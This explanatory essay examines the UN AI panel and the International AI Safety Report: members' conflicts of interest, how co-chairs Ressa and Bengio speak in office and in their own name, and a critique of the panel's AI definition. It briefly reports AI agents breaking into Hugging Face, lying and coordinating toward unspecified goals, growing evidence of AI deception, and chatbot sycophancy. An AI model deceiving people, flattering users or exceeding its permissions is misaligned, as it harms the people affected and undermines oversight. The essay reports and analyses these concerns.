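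The panel relies on disclosure to guard against conflicts of interest. Candidates had to declare financial, professional and personal interests when they applied, and members must keep their declarations up to date. When the EU asked about members' ties to technology companies, Ressa also cited confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can see documents or attend meetings. She said members openly raise any suspicions of undue influence among themselves. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) regards the panel as a good example because the UN assessed candidates' interests before nomination and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal.

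These safeguards may well work, but the public could not check, because the panel had not published the individual declarations by July. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish them and to set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest. The IPCC also keeps its authors' declarations confidential, but it has such a committee to review them.

Bengio's interests show why publishing the declarations would help. Kahl reports that the British government awarded LawZero a grant of up to £697,756 from an AI safety research programme, and that Bengio sits on the programme's advisory board. A minister told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about members' declarations and recusals. Kahl presents this as a question for the institutions and does not accuse Bengio of anything. The UN's rules would require Bengio to declare his work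 at LawZero, and since that work is public knowledge, publishing the declaration would do him little harm.

The most serious accusation came four days after the September brief. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British outlet Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. The headline names OpenAI and Anthropic. It quotes only the word "conflicts", which does not establish whose interests the UN meant or whether it conceded any wrongdoing. The panel's rules are written on the assumption that some members will have conflicts to disclose, so the UN could acknowledge conflicts without admitting that a donor influenced a finding.

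## What the chairs say about AI risk, in office and in their own name

The Safety Report and the UN panel's reports are not allowed to recommend policies. In speeches, press briefings and interviews, their chairs often express more worry than is found in the reports they present, and sometimes tell governments what to do. A statement's meaning depends on whether the chair is speaking for a panel or as a private citizen, and listeners can't always tell.

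### Bengio on the Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

In his post on the 2024 interim report, Bengio described a synthesis of "scientific evidence and arguments" about the safety of "current and anticipated" AI systems. This was modest and accurate, since much of the case for extreme risks then rested on arguments about systems that nobody had built. In January 2025, *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), from his institute, Mila, presented the first full edition as a "global handbook on AI safety". This was a larger claim, but it was about the report's usefulness, not the size of the risk.

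By the launch of the second edition in February 2026, Bengio thought there was evidence for several concerns that had been "only theoretical until this year", as he said in an interview published as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He cited a cyberattack in late 2025 in which hackers, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. AI had become more useful to hackers much faster than anyone had learned to detect and block such use. This, he said, "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", though he did not tell them what to do.

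He gave two other answers explicitly as a researcher, not as chair. The first was on policy. He said that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement on AI because each wants the others to follow rules, as with nuclear weapons. The second was on whether scientists could solve the alignment problem, that of making AI pursue the goals people intend, before AI transforms society. "I really don't know," he said. By answering as a researcher, he avoided speaking for the report's 100 or so contributors, who disagree on that question.

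### Two co-chairs on one report

On 1 July 2026 Ressa and Bengio presented the UN panel's preliminary report to journalists by video link. The United Nations' transcript of the briefing is machine-made and misspells Bengio's name as "Ben-Joah", so its quotations need checking. The press release does not include Ressa's description of the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But the same words appear in the automatic transcript of her June speech, published by UN Transcripts, so a transcription error is unlikely. IPS News also quoted Bengio's remark that "intelligence gives power" with the same wording as the briefing transcript.

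Kawamori, in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, mistakenly credited Ressa with the line "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand". The United Nations (2026) attributed the line to Guterres in its press release.

Ressa told the journalists that AI's progress was accelerating, that power was concentrating and that nobody could guarantee control. On a test of 2,500 questions that experts had designed to be too hard for AI, the best score had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. She spoke most personally about the information environment, the subject of her career. She argued that generative AI spreads lies as social media did, but faster, more cheaply and with a version for each reader, and that a society without shared facts loses trust and then democracy. She told Kawamori that this was an "information Armageddon".

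In the press release, Bengio cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or in the hands of malicious users.

At the briefing Bengio described several plausible futures. Progress could stall within a month, though he saw no evidence of a plateau, or it could continue exponentially. It could also speed up, because companies already use their own AI to write most of the code for its next version. If AI became as good at AI research as the best humans, a company could run millions of copies to design a better successor, which would then design a better one still. Some people in the companies thought this might be 18 months to two years away, but Bengio called himself "agnostic".

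He also said that if progress levels off, poorer countries will soon reach the same plateau as everyone else, but if it continues, the leaders will pull further ahead and gain economic and military power and influence over public opinion. So the concentration of power that worries Ressa would be worst if progress continues, which is also when Bengio most fears a loss of control.

Bengio said he was agnostic "as a researcher", but then said his role was to warn that the world was not ready. He was appearing as co-chair, and it's unclear whether he meant that role or his role as a researcher.

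The co-chairs also published a joint message with the report, and it is considerably stronger than the report. The UN panel wrote in its preliminary report that the concentration of AI capabilities "could enable authoritarian capture". In the message, quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026), the co-chairs wrote that AI "is becoming a weapon and a tool of domination". They also called the magnitude of the risks "grossly underestimated". It's hard to see what evidence could settle that claim, because it is a judgement about other people's judgement. In the press release, Ressa counted "our species" among the things at risk if the world stayed on its present course.

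If the report expresses the minimum level of concern on the panel, the co-chairs may well be more concerned than the text suggests. But they signed the message as co-chairs, so a government could easily mistake it for a finding of all 40 members, and any member who had argued for the word "could" would have grounds to complain.

### How they use the evidence dilemma

The Safety Report's evidence dilemma covers the risks of acting too early and too late. The UN panel also warns about waiting but says much less about acting too soon. Bengio repeated the panel's version on 1 July. Ressa mentioned both dangers, saying that policy fails when it waits for evidence and also "when it acts without it". She then favored acting, because some mistakes with AI may be irreversible, and said that governments would need courage.

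A Reuters reporter was surprised that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank did not seem more worried about the gap between rich and poor countries in AI. Bengio answered that economists wait for strong evidence and that a study takes a year or two, by which time AI has moved on. He said such caution had earned these institutions their reputation but "might not be appropriate now". Ressa was kinder, calling their position "honest uncertainty".

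The preliminary report's evidence on jobs supports both of them. Employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Bengio advised taking the early signs seriously without betting everything on them. This is sensible but not neutral, because a labour ministry that followed his advice would start preparing before the evidence was conclusive.

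### Speaking for themselves

When a Canadian journalist asked on 1 July what the panel would do if governments and companies ignored it, Ressa said she was answering "not as a panel chair". Journalists, she said, would then have to take the facts to citizens, who could decide whether they wanted something better from their governments. In June she had told the General Assembly how the members kept their findings from being "corrupted", then withdrawn the word as "a journalist word" and apologised to the panel.

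Bengio and Ressa had both backed much more specific demands before they joined the UN panel. In September 2025 Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. The call, which Bengio signed, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable limits to what AI may do. The next month Bengio also signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

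Bengio was already chair of the Safety Report when he signed, but its rules forbid recommendations only in the report itself. His signature shows which way he leans, which is useful for readers to know but makes the chair look less neutral. The UN panel's members elected him and Ressa less than six months after the first appeal, so they could have known what both wanted.

Bengio was especially outspoken in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 11 September he wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that AI agents had recently done things that would be crimes if a human did them, and had coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. He wanted readers to ask why before deciding what to do, and argued that risk management was about more than cybersecurity, corporate responsibility or regulation. Ten days later the UN panel published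 its brief on the same breach, which gave a similar diagnosis. Its members may simply have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence, but it is difficult to separate Bengio's own analysis from the panel's.

On 15 September Bengio told the news agency AFP that the world needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms. BNN Bloomberg's headline, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), is a little stronger than what he said. He said there was a reason "that companies are saying" that AI is moving too fast and "that we're losing control". He evidently agrees, since he added that people like him had expected this for a long time. He also mentioned the destruction of humanity, but called it "an extreme" and said that the shutdown of a banking system would be serious enough.

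The day after the interview, Canada and Germany awarded Bengio's non-profit LawZero $300 million. Germany is also one of four donors to the UN panel, which he co-chairs. He held his views long before the grant, so it hardly explains them, but it makes it more important to publish his declaration of interests.

By then, governments were making similar demands. On 21 September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that the United States and China did not join them. Two days later, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that talks about AI must not turn into "global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's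 *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Bengio continued to warn about AI's dangers in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), published on 24 November. The day before, Guterres had asked governments to set up a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Unlike Guterres, who can make such a request as Secretary-General, the co-chairs can make it only in their own name.

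### Would recommendations spoil the evidence?

Journalists at the July briefing kept asking for recommendations. Al Jazeera's reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine AI models before release. The US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its most advanced models and let them return only the night before. Ressa answered that avoiding prescriptions made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", and that governments could do the prescribing at the Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. Bengio said recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence.

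An AFP reporter objected that thirty years earlier the IPCC's climate scientists had also concentrated on describing the science, "and it didn't work", so many of them had since begun telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different kinds of things, and that when people mix them, "the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. He added that he and Ressa, like many of their colleagues, take part in policy debates outside the panel.

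His example doesn't really support his argument. The IPCC makes no policy recommendations, yet governments fight over its summaries because they have to approve every line. That is a good reason to keep governments away from the text, as the UN panel does, but it shows little about the effect of making recommendations. The UN's earlier advisory body did make recommendations, and one of them led to the panel's creation.

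A better argument for leaving out policy recommendations is that to recommend a licensing system or a pause, the members would have to weigh economic growth against safety, and expertise in computer science or medicine doesn't entitle anyone to do that for 193 countries. Such recommendations would also give the United States, which voted against the panel's membership, another reason to dismiss its findings.

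The AFP reporter was right that description may not be enough. The Global Dialogue can only look for agreement among governments, and Kratsios's speech suggests that the American government wants to agree to very little. But a recommendation from the panel would meet the same resistance and would not bind anyone either. The climate scientists who turned to advocacy did so outside the IPCC's reports, and Bengio defends that arrangement.

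The co-chairs mix evidence and advice more than they suggest. Ressa told the same briefing that the panel's strongest "directional claim" was that governance should move from content moderation to the design of systems. "You regulate the persuasion and manipulation machinery itself," she said. When a reporter from Rappler, Ressa's own news site, asked how to fill the gaps in the evidence, Bengio said this was a request for a recommendation, then argued for more investment in independent research. Ressa asked for independent evaluators to have access to AI systems and for common standards for reporting energy and water use.

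The preliminary report has similar passages. After noting that AI reflects few of the world's languages and cultures, the panel wrote that "proactive investment is needed." Media Rights Agenda read such passages as advice, reporting that the panel "calls for greater investment" in data for underrepresented languages. The co-chairs declined to endorse the most contested measures, such as compulsory testing by an international body. That limit is reasonable, but it is more accurate to say that the panel avoids controversial recommendations than that it makes none.

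### Did Bengio's views shape the definition of AI?

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, thinks Bengio's views affected even the report's definition of AI. In a Tech Policy Press essay of 16 July 2026, he argues that Bengio, in his concern with existential risk, treats AI as an independent actor, which "displaces human accountability". He calls the result "the system from nowhere", a machine that nobody seems to have built. He thinks companies benefit because policymakers ask what AI might do instead of who designed it to do that, and because warnings about its terrifying power are free advertising.

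He compares the panel's definition with two from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and one from the EU's AI Act:

| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | Systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | A system "is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
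| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Systems act "with varying degrees of autonomy" |

Salvaggio is right about the wording. The panel's definition does not mention developers, and describes machines that "perceive, learn and act". The explanation that follows mentions people only as the source of the "human cultural traces" from which AI learns. The panel also defines an AI agent as a system that acts towards goals, without saying whose goals they are.

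The case against Bengio is much weaker. The OECD removed "human-defined" in November 2023, long before the UN panel existed. Since the 1990s, a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig has also described AI agents as systems that "perceive" and "act". More importantly, Bengio's worry about losing control is largely about objectives. In June he told the General Assembly that scientists did not yet know how to ensure control over the goals AI systems pursue. If he had written the definition to suit his concerns, he would probably have kept the objectives in.

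Salvaggio also doesn't show who drafted the definition. Forty members had to accept the report, and the co-chairs had no casting vote. The panel claimed only "a broad consensus", so some members may not have liked the definition. But Salvaggio himself offers a simpler explanation, which is that a panel seeking consensus under a mandate of neutrality could hardly name the conflicts between the AI industry and the people it harms. Forty people looking for wording that nobody will object to may well choose a sentence that leaves out who is acting.

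Elsewhere in the report, the panel does hold people responsible. It wrote that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and that assurance of safety largely depends on "developer goodwill". Salvaggio quotes with approval the panel's finding that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. Bengio likewise said at the July briefing that AI was "not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it under rules and incentives they can change. Around the time of the Global Dialogue, he blamed "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" for the speed and direction of AI, as quoted in ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*.

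Salvaggio's criticism is stronger when aimed at particular sentences. The panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users, although companies trained them in ways that encouraged it and then released them. He also finds almost nothing in the report about the people who label training data or their working conditions. He goes too far on deception, arguing that models did not learn to lie and that developers prompted them in ways that allowed it. A company can be fully responsible for a system and still not have intended or foreseen what it does, as with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. The panel could make both points in its 2027 report, starting by putting the developers back into the definition.
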